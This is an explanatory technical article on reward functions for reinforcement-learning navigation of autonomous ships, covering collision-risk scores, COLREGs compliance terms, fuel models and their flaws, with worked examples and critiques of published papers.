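# Reward design for autonomous ships: balancing collision avoidance, fuel and emissions, and arrival time

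## Autonomous ships, reinforcement learning and the reward function

An autonomous ship is one whose systems can choose and carry out its movements without a person doing so. When a merchant ship is under way, the system chooses a course and speed and keeps revising them as traffic, currents and the time left before arrival change. One way to build such a system is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The reward function is the rule that produces this score.

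An autonomous ship should keep well clear of other vessels, burn little fuel (and so emit little carbon dioxide), and reach port on time. The reward function combines these goals into one number, so whoever writes it also decides how much fuel an extra half-mile of clearance is worth and how much risk is acceptable to avoid an hour's delay. Most of the evidence on how such reward functions perform comes from simulation, because few autonomous ships are now at sea and people still supervise them.

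### Autonomous ships in late 2026

The clearest examples in commercial service are four Japanese coastal vessels: a 500-passenger ferry, two container ships and a roll-on/roll-off cargo ship. They belong to MEGURI2040, a programme launched in 2020 by the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese philanthropic body. According to the foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026), the last of the four passed its government inspection on 25 March 2026. The foundation rates them at "Level 4", meaning they can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. That label comes from the scale for self-driving cars, because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, was still discussing definitions for ships.

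People still remain on board. In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), the project director, Satoru Kuwahara, says the bridge can be empty when conditions permit, but the design lets the crew step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes unstable. He expects a coaster of 749 gross tons to need three navigation watchkeepers instead of the current six. The classification society ClassNK (2026), which certifies ships against technical standards, gave the container ship *Genbu* a notation for conditional autonomy with a human monitoring the system. This is more modest than "Level 4" and probably describes an ordinary day on board better. NYK describes software that uses image recognition and automatic radar analysis to plan an avoidance route and steer the ship along it. The company does not mention reinforcement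 learning.

Projects elsewhere have similar or smaller ambitions. *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* (The Maritime Executive, June 2026) reports that most recent ventures only assist the bridge team, but describes one that goes further. The Korean firm Avikus and its partners are studying whether the bridge of a 325,000-deadweight-ton ore carrier could be left empty for parts of an ocean passage, where traffic is light. In *Autonomy Offshore*, Reiner (2026) considers a large cargo ship crossing an ocean with no crew a longer-term prospect, but points out that much smaller uncrewed craft already survey seabeds and inspect pipelines. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the American classification society ABS, also sees attention moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

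In May 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Code applies to cargo ships, took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not mandatory. Its standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and the master remains responsible for the vessel at all times, even from ashore. The IMO plans to develop a binding version in 2028, expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and would bring it into force on 1 January 2032. At its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 in IMO's *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026), the committee is due to re-establish a working group that will plan a trial period for the voluntary Code.

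Accounts differ on how the Code classifies autonomy, which matters for anyone designing a ship's controller. gCaptain describes four degrees, from decision support for a crew on board to a fully autonomous ship. According to Shipping Australia (2026), the Code does not assign degrees to whole ships but covers how each function works within defined operating conditions. The second reading suits the Japanese vessels better, because a ship that steers itself in open water and returns to manual control in a crowded strait does not have a single degree of autonomy.

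### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Reinforcement learning divides a task into time steps. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and responds with an *action*. The simulator computes what happens next and returns one number, the *reward*. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*, and training adjusts the policy so that its actions bring more reward.

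One example is the policy trained in *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Its state has two parts. The first is nine numbers for the ship's position, destination, speed and heading and the direction of the current, with two numbers for each of the two angles. The second is a 64 by 64 grid of the surrounding traffic, centred on the ship, which records which cells contain a vessel and the speed and direction of each vessel. If the grid covers ten nautical miles by ten, the paper's example size, each cell is about 290 metres across. The action is a change of heading plus a speed through water, which is speed relative to the water around the hull. The simulator adds the current to find the speed over ground, which is speed relative to the seabed, and moves the ship accordingly.

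The reward in the same paper penalises lateness, but the nine numbers the policy receives include no information about how much time is left. The policy can learn a speed that usually gets the ship in on time, but it has no direct way to detect that a particular voyage is running behind.

What training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a voyage. Most algorithms shrink later rewards slightly by means of a *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1:

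$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ keeps long sums manageable, but it also affects the relative weight of the objectives. Suppose a voyage lasts 20 hours, divided into 200 six-minute steps, and earns a bonus of 30 points on arrival. At departure, that bonus counts for about 4 points with γ = 0.99 and about 25 with γ = 0.999. Fuel burned in the first hour counts almost in full either way. Changing γ therefore changes the importance of arriving relative to saving fuel early on, even though both reward terms stay the same.

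A policy starts out acting almost at random and must get into dangerous situations many times before it learns to avoid them, so it is trained in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and a second to estimate the return the ship can expect from its current state. After each batch of simulated experience, PPO makes actions that did better than the estimate more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how much the policy can change in a single update.

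### Closest approach and the rules of the road

To reward a ship for keeping clear, a designer needs a measure of how close a future pass will be. The usual one comes from assuming that both ships hold their course and speed. The *distance at closest point of approach* (DCPA) is how near they will come on that assumption, and the *time to closest point of approach* (TCPA) is how long until they do. Let **p** be the position of the other vessel, the *target ship*, relative to the controlled vessel, the *own ship*. Let **v** be the target's velocity relative to the own ship. Then

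$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \text{DCPA} = |\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{v}\cdot\text{TCPA}|.$$

In this example, the own ship is heading north at 12 knots (a knot is one nautical mile, 1,852 metres, per hour). A target ship 5 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north is heading west, also at 12 knots. Relative to the own ship, the target moves southwest. The formulas show that the ships will be closest in 22.5 minutes (the TCPA), when they will be 0.7 nautical miles apart (the DCPA). The own ship reaches the crossing point first and passes ahead of the target.

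DCPA measures the size of the gap and carries no information about who should have moved. That is the business of the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which date from 1972. For two power-driven vessels in sight of one another and at risk of collision, they distinguish three encounters:

- **Head-on.** The ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Both turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side.
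- **Crossing.** The ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead of it.
- **Overtaking.** A ship that comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam (the line straight out from its side) keeps clear, on whichever side it passes.

When one ship has to give way, the other must at first "stand on", holding its course and speed so that the first can predict where it will be. The stand-on ship may manoeuvre once the other is clearly failing to act, and must do so when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. A give-way ship should act early and change its course or speed enough for the other ship to notice. In fog, a different rule applies and there is no stand-on ship. Fishing boats and sailing vessels also have certain privileges. The regulations require a "safe distance" but don't specify a figure, so anyone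 who writes a reward function has to choose one.

In the crossing on the chart, the target is to starboard, so the own ship must give way. A turn of 13 degrees to starboard would be about the worst response, because it reduces the DCPA to almost nothing. As the turn increases, the own ship passes closer ahead of the target, then passes behind it at a growing distance. At 40 degrees, it passes behind the target, as intended under the crossing rule, with a DCPA of 1.5 miles. If a learning algorithm tries small changes first, its safety score will therefore get worse before it gets better.

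### One complete reward function

Zhang and colleagues print their whole reward, which makes it a useful specimen. Three parts of it apply at every time step *t*, and a fourth, $b_t$, depends on the ship's situation:

$$r_t = 1.5\,g_t - f_t - s_t + b_t$$

$$
b_t = \begin{cases}
+30 & \text{on arrival: } d_t < \omega(e) \\
-1.0 & \text{when moving away: } d_t > d_{t-1} \\
-0.1\,d_t & \text{when late and not yet there: } d_t \ge \omega(e) \\
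0 & \text{in all other cases}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $d_t$ is the present distance to the destination and $d_{t-1}$ the distance one step earlier. Each part pays or charges for something different:

- **30** pays for arriving, which means coming within a distance ω(*e*) of the destination.
- **1.5 $g_t$** pays for progress, at 1.5 points for each nautical mile by which the ship has closed the distance.
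- **−$f_t$** charges for fuel, as predicted by a statistical model and scaled to the size of the ship.
- **−$s_t$** charges for collision risk, through a score between 0 and 1 built from DCPA and TCPA.
- **−1.0** is a flat charge for any step that ends farther from the destination than it began.
- **−0.1 $d_t$** charges for lateness at every step after the deadline, and charges more the farther the ship still has to go.

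A ship that is both late and moving away meets the second and third conditions, and the equation does not specify which line applies.

The arrival distance ω(*e*) shrinks as training goes on, starting at 5 nautical miles. This is the "curriculum" of the paper's title: an untrained policy collects its first arrival bonuses by getting roughly to the right place, and later has to be more exact. (The paper describes the schedule as running from harder tasks to simpler ones, but a shrinking target surely makes the task harder.)

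The multipliers in a reward like this are its *weights*, and together they set an *exchange rate* between objectives. One step at the highest possible risk score lowers the reward by 1 point, the same as giving up two-thirds of a mile of progress. The corresponding rate for fuel is harder to work out because the paper gives neither the value of α, the scaling constant in the fuel term, nor the length of a time step.

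Zhang and colleagues built their simulator from ship-tracking data for a busy part of the Indian Ocean. The data came from the Automatic Identification System, through which merchant ships broadcast their position, course and speed by radio. To add variety, the team trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to produce synthetic tracks that resemble the recorded ones. The simulator includes hundreds of vessels and currents that vary from month to month following historical patterns. Its fuel model was trained on two years of operating records from several hundred ocean-going ships. Much of this data is proprietary, so other groups cannot easily rebuild the simulator. All the test voyages took place in the simulator, with time limits of 21 and 46 hours.

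### An example voyage, and why its objectives conflict

An example voyage with round numbers shows the trade-offs more plainly than the Indian Ocean case. A ship has to travel 240 nautical miles in 20 hours, so it must average 12 knots. At that speed it burns one tonne of fuel an hour, or 20 tonnes in all. There is no current, and fuel per hour rises as the cube of speed, a common approximation for a ship's main engine. A faster ship spends fewer hours at sea, so fuel for the whole voyage rises as the square of speed.

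| Constant speed | Time at sea | Arrival | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 24 h | 4 h late | 13.9 t |
| 11 knots | 21 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min late | 16.8 t |
| 12 knots | 20 h | on time | 20.0 t |
| 13 knots | 18 h 28 min | 1 h 32 min early | 23.5 t |

Slowing from 12 knots to 10 saves almost a third of the fuel and makes the ship four hours late. If the reward penalises fuel use but not lateness, training will favour the slowest speed the simulator allows. With a large penalty for lateness and a very small one for fuel, the ship will sail fast and may arrive early and wait at anchor.

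Other ships complicate this. Suppose the crossing described earlier happens halfway through the voyage. The own ship can keep its course and speed, turn 40 degrees to starboard for 17 minutes and then steer for its destination again, or slow to 6 knots for 28 minutes. After either manoeuvre, it can accept the delay or speed up for the rest of the voyage to recover the lost time. The figures below treat turns and changes of speed as instantaneous, but a loaded ship takes many minutes to lose half its speed and would have to start slowing down sooner.

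| Response | Closest pass | Arrival | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0.7 miles, ahead of the target | on time | 20.0 t |
| Turn, accept the delay | 1.4 miles, behind it | 4 min late | 20.1 t |
| Turn, then catch up | 1.4 miles, behind it | on time | 20.2 t |
| Slow down, accept the delay | 1.3 miles, behind it | 14 min late | 19.8 t |
| Slow down, then catch up | 1.3 miles, behind it | on time | 20.3 t |

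The detour doubles the clearance but adds either a few minutes to the voyage or about 200 kilograms to fuel use. Slowing down gives nearly as much clearance and saves fuel, but delays arrival by 14 minutes. Holding course and speed keeps fuel use low and the ship on schedule, but the ship crosses the other's bow when it should give way.

The row a trained policy chooses depends on the terms and weights in its reward. For two ships 200 metres long and 30 metres wide, the risk score of Zhang and colleagues falls to zero once the DCPA exceeds half a mile, and it does not account for which ship passes ahead. All five rows are therefore equally safe under this score by the time the ships draw level. Holding on then scores better than either turn, or than slowing down and catching up, because it burns less fuel and is never later. Only slowing down and arriving 14 minutes late uses less fuel than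 holding on, saving about 0.2 tonnes.

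## The safety term

In the crossing example, holding course scored well because of how the safety term converts collision risk into a number. Designers have done this in several ways. The simplest terms penalize collisions or being close to an object, while others use a predicted closest passing distance or add separate penalties for breaking the rules of the road.

### Penalties for collision and closeness

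A safety term can be as simple as a one-off penalty when the ship hits something, but published penalties differ greatly in size. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (Meyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) subtracts 2,000 points before weighting. *Aeolus Ocean* (Vekinis and Perantonis, 2023) subtracts a quarter of a point for every time step in contact, so a boat that stays stuck for 1,500 steps (about half a minute) loses 375. *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (Lin, Zhang and Yuen, 2026) subtracts 1 point. Its reward also gives up to 1 point per step for heading straight at the destination, so the penalty only cancels the reward for one well-aimed step. The larger loss is indirect, because a collision ends the run and the ship loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. Each penalty size implies a level of risk that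 the designer would accept. The reward of Zhang and colleagues has no collision penalty and relies on its risk score instead.

A policy learns slowly from a one-off collision penalty, however large. It receives no penalty whether it misses an obstacle by one metre or one mile, so it has to collide with obstacles to learn. Most designers therefore add a penalty that grows as the ship gets closer to an obstacle.

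Meyer and colleagues simulated a boat 4 metres wide with 225 range-finding beams, spread over 240 degrees and reaching 150 metres. Beam *i* measures a distance $x_i$ in metres at an angle $\theta_i$ from the bow, in radians. With their parameter values, the penalty is

$$r_{\text{close}} = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \dfrac{1}{0.005\,x_i^2}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+4|\theta_i|}.$$

Halving the distance to an obstacle quadruples the penalty, except that distances below one metre count as one metre. An obstacle dead ahead counts about seven times as much as one directly to the side. If every beam struck something 50 metres away, the boat would lose 0.08 points per step. At 10 metres it would lose 2 points per step, and after 1,000 such steps (140 seconds) it would have lost as many points as in a collision.

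This formula is a weighted average over beams, and the beam dead ahead carries only about a sixtieth of the total weight. A buoy 10 metres away that only this beam hits adds about 0.03 points. The low weighting did little harm in the paper's tests, where obstacles had an average radius of 30 metres and filled many beams at close range.

Those obstacles also stood still. When ships are moving, their current distance from each other is a poor guide to danger. Two vessels two miles apart may be moving away from each other, or they may be closing at 24 knots and five minutes from a collision.

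### The DCPA and TCPA score, worked by hand

Zhang and colleagues build their score from predicted passes. For each target ship *i*, they multiply a distance factor by a time factor, then average over *N* ships:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\text{DCPA}_i}{d_{\text{safe},i}}\right]_0^1\left[1-\frac{|\text{TCPA}_i|}{15\text{ min}}\right]_0^1$$

The brackets limit each factor to between 0 and 1. The safe distance, in nautical miles, depends on the lengths *L* and beams (widths) *B* of the own ship and the target ship:

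$$d_{\text{safe}} = \max\left(4\cdot\frac{L_{\text{own}}+B_{\text{own}}+L_{\text{target}}+B_{\text{target}}}{2\times 1852},\; 0.5\right)$$

For two ships, each 300 metres long and 45 metres wide, the lengths and widths add up to 690 metres. Half of that is 345 metres, and four times 345 is 1,380 metres, or 0.745 nautical miles.

Suppose one such target ship will pass 0.15 miles away (about 280 metres, less than a ship's length) in three minutes. The distance factor is 1 − 0.15/0.745 = 0.80, and the time factor is 1 − 3/15 = 0.80. If no other ship is around, the score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The reward gives 1.5 points per mile of progress, so the penalty for this step offsets 0.43 miles of progress.

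Adding 19 ships that pose no danger leaves the threat unchanged but lowers the average to 0.032, equivalent to about 40 metres of progress. A 12-knot ship covers that distance in just over six seconds.

The same arithmetic gives the total penalty for a collision. If the own ship holds a course straight through a target ship, the DCPA stays at zero, and the time factor rises from 0 to 1 and falls back over half an hour. The paper gives no step length, but assuming one-minute steps, the penalties add up to 15 points, half the arrival bonus. Among 20 ships, they add up to 0.75 points, equal to the reward for half a mile of progress.

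These figures come from the printed formula, and the code may differ. The paper doesn't define *N*. If *N* counts every vessel in the simulator, the dilution is far worse than in the example. If it counts only ships with a score above zero, a second ship that scores 0.05 would lower the average from 0.64 to 0.34, and the policy could reduce its penalty by steering so that a distant ship becomes slightly risky.

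A second problem is the absolute value of TCPA. TCPA turns negative once the ships have passed, so taking the absolute value gives a target ship that passed three minutes ago the same score as one that will pass in three minutes. The own ship can reduce this leftover penalty by manoeuvring, although the ships are already separating and the manoeuvre makes neither of them safer. Suppose the two ships met on opposite courses at 12 knots each and passed port to port at 0.15 miles. If the own ship turns 20 degrees to port three minutes later, the relative motion changes, which raises the calculated DCPA to 0.36 miles and cuts the score from 0.64 to 0.42.

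Slow encounters can also score zero, even at close range. A target ship 185 metres away and closing at 0.2 knots has a TCPA of 30 minutes and therefore a score of zero.

### Averages, maxima and sums

The formula would behave differently if it used the ships' highest score or the sum of their scores. In the table, "a dangerous ship" means the one described above, which scores 0.64. "A slightly risky ship" means one that will pass at 0.7 miles in two and a half minutes, which scores 0.05.

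| Traffic | Average | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous ship, no others | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One dangerous ship, 19 harmless | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Two dangerous ships, 18 harmless | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Twenty slightly risky ships | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.01 |

Averaging the scores rates 20 ordinary passes as worse than one imminent close call. The maximum ranks these correctly, but a second dangerous ship adds nothing to it, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding one threat while the other remains. The sum includes both threats, and harmless ships add nothing to it, but it has no upper limit. In a busy strait, small scores add up and may give safety more weight relative to fuel and time than the designer intended.

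Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) sum the penalties over vessels in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*. Vekinis and Perantonis do the same, but use only the most imminent collision to determine how much priority safety gets over progress. Either choice looks safer than averaging, although none of these papers compared two of the methods by training the same policy with each.

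Averaging also makes the safety results of Zhang and colleagues hard to interpret, because they measure safety by an accumulated score, presumably the sum of $s_t$ over the voyage. In their first 21-hour test, their policy accumulated 0.89, compared with 1.84 for a policy trained with another algorithm, DDPG. With 20 ships, one step at the highest possible risk from a single vessel adds only 0.05, so a total of 0.89 could come from a long series of mild encounters or from about 18 steps at that maximum risk. The results tables don't include collision counts or closest passing distances, which would distinguish the two cases.

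### What the COLREGs require beyond distance

Even a well-built distance penalty rewards only part of what the COLREGs require. When two 300-metre ships approach head-on at 12 knots each, Zhang and colleagues' score starts to rise at six miles apart, where the TCPA is 15 minutes. If the own ship turns about 14 degrees, the DCPA grows to the safe distance and the penalty disappears. A turn to port removes the penalty just as well as a turn to starboard, and so do seven two-degree turns in quick succession.

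The COLREGs do distinguish between these manoeuvres. The turn to port breaks Rule 14, the head-on rule, and the seven small turns go against Rule 8, under which crews should avoid a succession of small changes. These rules are partly about communication, since a watchkeeper who sees one clear turn knows what the other ship intends. Waltz, Paulig and Okhrin (2023), in *2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways*, prefer steering to speed changes partly because other ships can see a turn more easily, by eye or on radar.

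A distance penalty is also a poor match for the duties to give way and to stand on. As in the example voyage, a give-way ship can cross ahead of the other vessel, against Rule 15 (the crossing rule), and incur no penalty. Because the penalty rises for both ships as they get closer, the stand-on ship can reduce its own by turning away early, when it should keep its course and speed.

Larsen and colleagues offer the best argument for using risk anyway, reasoning that because the COLREGs exist to reduce collision risk, a good enough measure of risk could serve as a proxy for the rules. That is plausible if the measure treats port and starboard differently, but a symmetrical one gives the policy no incentive to choose the legal side. They also concede that Rules 6 (safe speed) and 8 are especially hard to quantify, and that sharp, visible manoeuvres are often energy-inefficient. A fuel term can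 therefore favour the small, late turns that Rule 8 discourages.

### A risk index with a starboard bias

Larsen and colleagues put their argument into practice with a *collision risk index*, which combines several signs of danger into one number. They calculate it for every target ship within 1,500 metres:

$$\text{CRI} = \max\left(0,\; 0.3\sqrt{u_{\text{DCPA}}\,u_{\text{TCPA}}} + 0.2\,u_{\text{bearing}} + 0.3\,u_{\text{distance}} + 0.2\,u_{\text{approach}}\right)$$

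The first four *u* values run from 0 (no risk) to 1 (highest risk). The last is the share of the target's speed that points at the own ship, and is negative when the target is moving away. The reward subtracts 10 times the index for each ship, before the weight that balances avoidance against following the planned path is applied.

The index avoids two of the problems in the DCPA and TCPA score. First, it treats approaching and departing ships differently. At a relative speed of one metre per second, the TCPA factor can start to rise about 25 minutes before the closest pass and reaches zero about five minutes after it. Second, a ship drifting closer at 0.2 knots still raises the index, because the time limits are longer when ships close slowly and distance has its own term.

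The starboard bias comes from the bearing term. A target ship 60 degrees off the starboard bow adds 1.6 points to the penalty at every step, while one 60 degrees off the port bow adds 0.4. The policy therefore receives a smaller penalty when it keeps other ships to port, as a starboard turn does in a head-on meeting. The own ship still crossed ahead of others, so the team added the approach term, which lowers the index when the own ship passes behind a target. They had started with weights from earlier literature that emphasised DCPA and TCPA, and had to shift weight to the other terms before the ship behaved as they wanted.

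### Terms for each kind of encounter

Vekinis and Perantonis also multiply their distance penalty by a factor that depends on the target's bearing. More unusually, they add a reward for making target ships appear to circle the own ship anticlockwise, as seen from above. This reward covers the normal outcome of both head-on and crossing encounters, because the target moves anticlockwise in each. In a port-to-port pass, the target moves from ahead, down the port side, to astern. When the own ship gives way to a target on its starboard side and passes behind it, the target crosses the own ship's bow from right to left. When a ship to port correctly gives way, it passes astern of the own ship from left to right.

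Local rules can conflict with it. On the lower Elbe in Germany, according to Waltz and colleagues, a vessel should overtake on the port side of the slower one. The slower vessel then passes down the own ship's starboard side, so its bearing moves clockwise.

The most explicit approach identifies the encounter first and applies a separate term to each type. Lin and colleagues surround the own ship with an elliptical safety zone, divided into sectors. When a target ship enters the zone, its position and bearing determine whether the encounter counts as head-on, overtaking, parallel, crossing with a duty to give way, or crossing with a duty to stand on. The reward then adds the matching term for every target ship, plus a penalty for any that comes closer than a minimum distance. The paper doesn't give the five terms, so readers can't calculate how a violation is weighted against, say, a shorter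 route. It describes the COLREGs as hard constraints, but the reward includes them as one of four terms added together, so enough progress could outweigh them.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs-compliant ship collision avoidance strategy based on proximal policy optimization algorithm*, classify encounters by relative bearing alone. A target within 15 degrees of the bow is head-on, one more than 112.5 degrees from the bow is overtaking, and anything between is crossing. As printed, this rule classifies a slow ship dead ahead on the same course as head-on, although the own ship is overtaking it. The crossing class also covers both sides, so it does not distinguish between when the own ship must give way and when it must stand on. The reward equation subtracts 500 points when the ship satisfies the COLREGs, which is almost certainly a misprint, since the text describes rewards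 for compliance and penalties for violations.

### How the papers checked compliance

To support their claim of compliance, Zhao and colleagues plot one crossing and one head-on meeting. They leave a test without the COLREGs term to future work. In the crossing, the own ship starts at (1000, 1000) and heads northeast, while the target starts at (1000, 4000) and heads southeast. The target is therefore 45 degrees off the own ship's port bow and must give way. They present the own ship's early turn to starboard as compliance with Rule 15, but on these coordinates the own ship should at first have held its course.

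Larsen and colleagues tested more systematically. They ran 100 episodes each of a head-on meeting, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port, varying the target's angles by up to five degrees, and report correct behaviour in every episode. The simulated vessel was a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship in calm water, and each test involved one target ship. During training, the target ships moved in straight lines and never gave way. This teaches standing on poorly, because a policy that holds its course learns that the other ship will not give way.

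Vekinis and Perantonis tested encounters in which both vessels were trained agents that could react to each other. They repeated an overtaking, a head-on and a crossing scenario 100 times each and saw the same lawful outcome every time. Because each agent had learned among others like itself, the result may not carry over to encounters with human crews.

Lin and colleagues come closest to measuring compliance with each rule separately. They report how often the ship turns right in head-on meetings (Rule 14), keeps clear when overtaking (Rule 13) and yields to a vessel on its right (Rule 15). They also retrained the policy with parts of the reward removed. Using only the distance terms noticeably worsened clearance when overtaking. Using either the distance terms or the COLREGs terms alone lowered the success rate by 6 to 12%, and passing distances were about 25% larger with the full reward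 than with either alone. This is the most direct evidence in these papers that adding an explicit rule term to a distance penalty helps, although it comes from a single simulator.

The rates exclude standing on, even though the reward has a term for it. A right turn counts toward them whether it is early and obvious or late and slight. The rates also don't establish that the policy is safe. In the simulated port of Rotterdam, the hardest of the three settings, the full policy still collided in 6.3% of runs.

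## The fuel and emissions term

The fuel term applies at every time step, with or without traffic nearby, because the ship burns fuel throughout the voyage. To calculate it, a simulator works out how much engine power the commanded speed requires, how much fuel the engine burns to deliver that power and, if the designer counts emissions, how much carbon dioxide the fuel produces. The reward function then subtracts the weighted result.

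### From speed to power, fuel and CO2

The cube law used for the example voyage comes from water resistance, which rises roughly as the square of speed because a faster hull meets more water each second and also pushes it aside faster. Power is resistance multiplied by speed, so it rises as the cube. If the engine burns a fixed amount of fuel per unit of energy, fuel per hour rises as the cube too. A voyage of distance *D* at speed *v* takes *D*/*v* hours, which removes one power of speed:

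$$\text{fuel per hour} = k v^3, \qquad \text{fuel per voyage} = k v^3 \cdot \frac{D}{v} = k D v^2$$

For the 240-mile example voyage, the table uses an assumed engine fuel consumption of 170 grams per kilowatt-hour and the official emission factor for light fuel oil, 3.151 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel.

| Speed | Time | Engine power | Fuel per hour | Fuel per voyage | CO2 per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
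| 10 knots | 24 h | 3,400 kW | 0.58 t | 13.9 t | 43.8 t |
| 12 knots | 20 h | 5,900 kW | 1.00 t | 20.0 t | 63.0 t |
| 15 knots | 16 h | 11,500 kW | 1.95 t | 31.3 t | 98.5 t |

These figures apply only to a steady speed. If the ship covers half the distance at 10 knots and half at 15, it still takes 20 hours but burns 22.6 tonnes. A reward that estimated fuel from the average speed would miss the extra 2.6 tonnes, so the simulator should calculate fuel at each time step.

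The IMO uses a fuller version of the cube law to estimate shipping emissions. As Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) explain in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, it sets main-engine power at

$$P = C \cdot P_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{T}{T_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{0.66} \left(\frac{v}{v_{\text{ref}}}\right)^3,$$

where *T* is the draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), *C* corrects for weather and marine growth on the hull, and the reference values come from the ship's specifications. The IMO method also adjusts for engine efficiency, which is best at 78% of rated power. At 30%, its formula gives about 10% more fuel per kilowatt-hour.

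### Where the cube law fails

The cube law covers only propulsion, but a ship also runs generators and boilers, which burn fuel at any speed. If they use 100 kilograms an hour on the example ship, slowing from 12 knots to 10 cuts total fuel use by 26%, compared with 31% for the main engine alone.

Propulsion power itself may also depart from the cube law. *Towards Improved Prediction of Ship Performance* (2022) found that a loaded tanker's power rose with speed to the power of about 2.8 above a certain speed, but only about 1.8 below it. With an exponent of 1.8, slowing from 12 knots to 10 would save 14% of the fuel for the voyage. Kasahara and colleagues cite similar findings by Adland and colleagues (2020) for a small tanker fleet, which followed the cube law near its design speed but had a lower exponent at the speeds it usually sailed. A reward based on a strict cube law can therefore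 overstate the benefit of sailing very slowly.

### Learned fuel models

One alternative is to train a model on fuel records, as Zhang and colleagues did. They used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Its 86 inputs describe the ship's size and type, its position, the distance travelled, its speed over ground and the date and time. The output is tonnes of fuel per hour for the main engine, auxiliary engine and other machinery together. On test data, the model explained 86.1% of the variation in fuel use (an R² of 0.861). The fuel term is

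$$f_t = \alpha \cdot \frac{\text{predicted fuel per hour}}{\text{gross tonnage}},$$

where gross tonnage is a measure of a ship's internal volume. Because α is unpublished, the weight on fuel is unknown. For a ship of 30,000 gross tons burning one tonne an hour, the penalty is 1 point per step if α is 30,000, but only 0.00003 points if α is 1.

The unpublished length of a time step matters just as much, because the penalty at each step uses fuel per hour, however long the step is. Halving the step length would double the number of steps and therefore the total fuel penalty, but the total reward for progress would stay the same.

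The test results suggest that other terms could easily outweigh fuel. In the third test voyage, three policies reached the destination with fuel totals of 9.0, 20.9 and 28.6 (the paper gives no unit) and returns of 148.6, 155.0 and 145.0. The policy that used the least fuel had a lower return than one that used 2.3 times as much. Their risk scores differed by only about 0.4 points, so most of the gap in return must come from the progress, arrival and lateness terms.

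An R² of 86.1% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The data covered many ships, so a model could achieve much of that score by learning that large ships burn more fuel than small ones. But a policy controls one ship and can't change its size, so the reward needs accurate predictions of how that ship's fuel use changes with its speed, which the paper does not test.

Kasahara and colleagues tested how predicted fuel use responds to speed in models trained on the annual fuel reports of bulk carriers and container ships. They raised or lowered every speed at sea by a fixed percentage and compared the predicted change in fuel with the IMO formula. The pure machine-learning models had predicted total fuel to within a few percent, but their predictions for bulk carriers barely changed with speed. Some versions predicted less fuel at higher speeds. A policy trained with such a model would earn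 little reward for slowing down.

The IMO formula had the opposite fault. It responded strongly to speed but overestimated total fuel by 6.5% for bulk carriers and 13.9% for container ships. This fault is less harmful in a reward function, because a uniform 6.5% overestimate has the same effect as a 6.5% higher fuel weight, which the designer can correct, whereas a flat response to speed removes the incentive to slow down. Kasahara and colleagues also combined the two approaches by training a model to correct the formula without any speed-related inputs, which preserved the formula's percentage response to speed.

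Their models learned from annual totals, so a model trained on more detailed records, like that of Zhang and colleagues, may respond better. But a decision tree's predictions stop changing above the fastest speed in its training data. If the simulator lets the ship go faster than that, the extra speed adds nothing to predicted fuel per hour.

Test scores can also mislead when the test records closely resemble the training records. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) used 3.9 million one-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. When they split the records at random, XGBoost reached an R² of 0.98. When they trained it on earlier records and tested it on later ones, its R² was −0.10, worse than always guessing the average. A simple formula based on draught and the cube of speed beat every tuned tree-based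 model on the later data. Zhang and colleagues call their test set independent but don't say whether it came from later dates or from other ships.

### Currents and the wrong speed

The fuel model of Zhang and colleagues takes speed over ground as an input, but the policy commands speed through water, which the engine's load depends on. The table shows how a current affects the example ship, assuming the fuel model has learned the cube law perfectly in still water.

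| Current | Speed through water | Speed over ground | Actual fuel per hour | Predicted fuel per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 knots | 12 knots | 1.00 t | 1.00 t |
| 2 knots against | 12 knots | 10 knots | 1.00 t | 0.58 t |
| 2 knots behind | 12 knots | 14 knots | 1.00 t | 1.59 t |
| 2 knots against | 14 knots | 12 knots | 1.59 t | 1.00 t |
| 2 knots behind | 10 knots | 12 knots | 0.58 t | 1.00 t |

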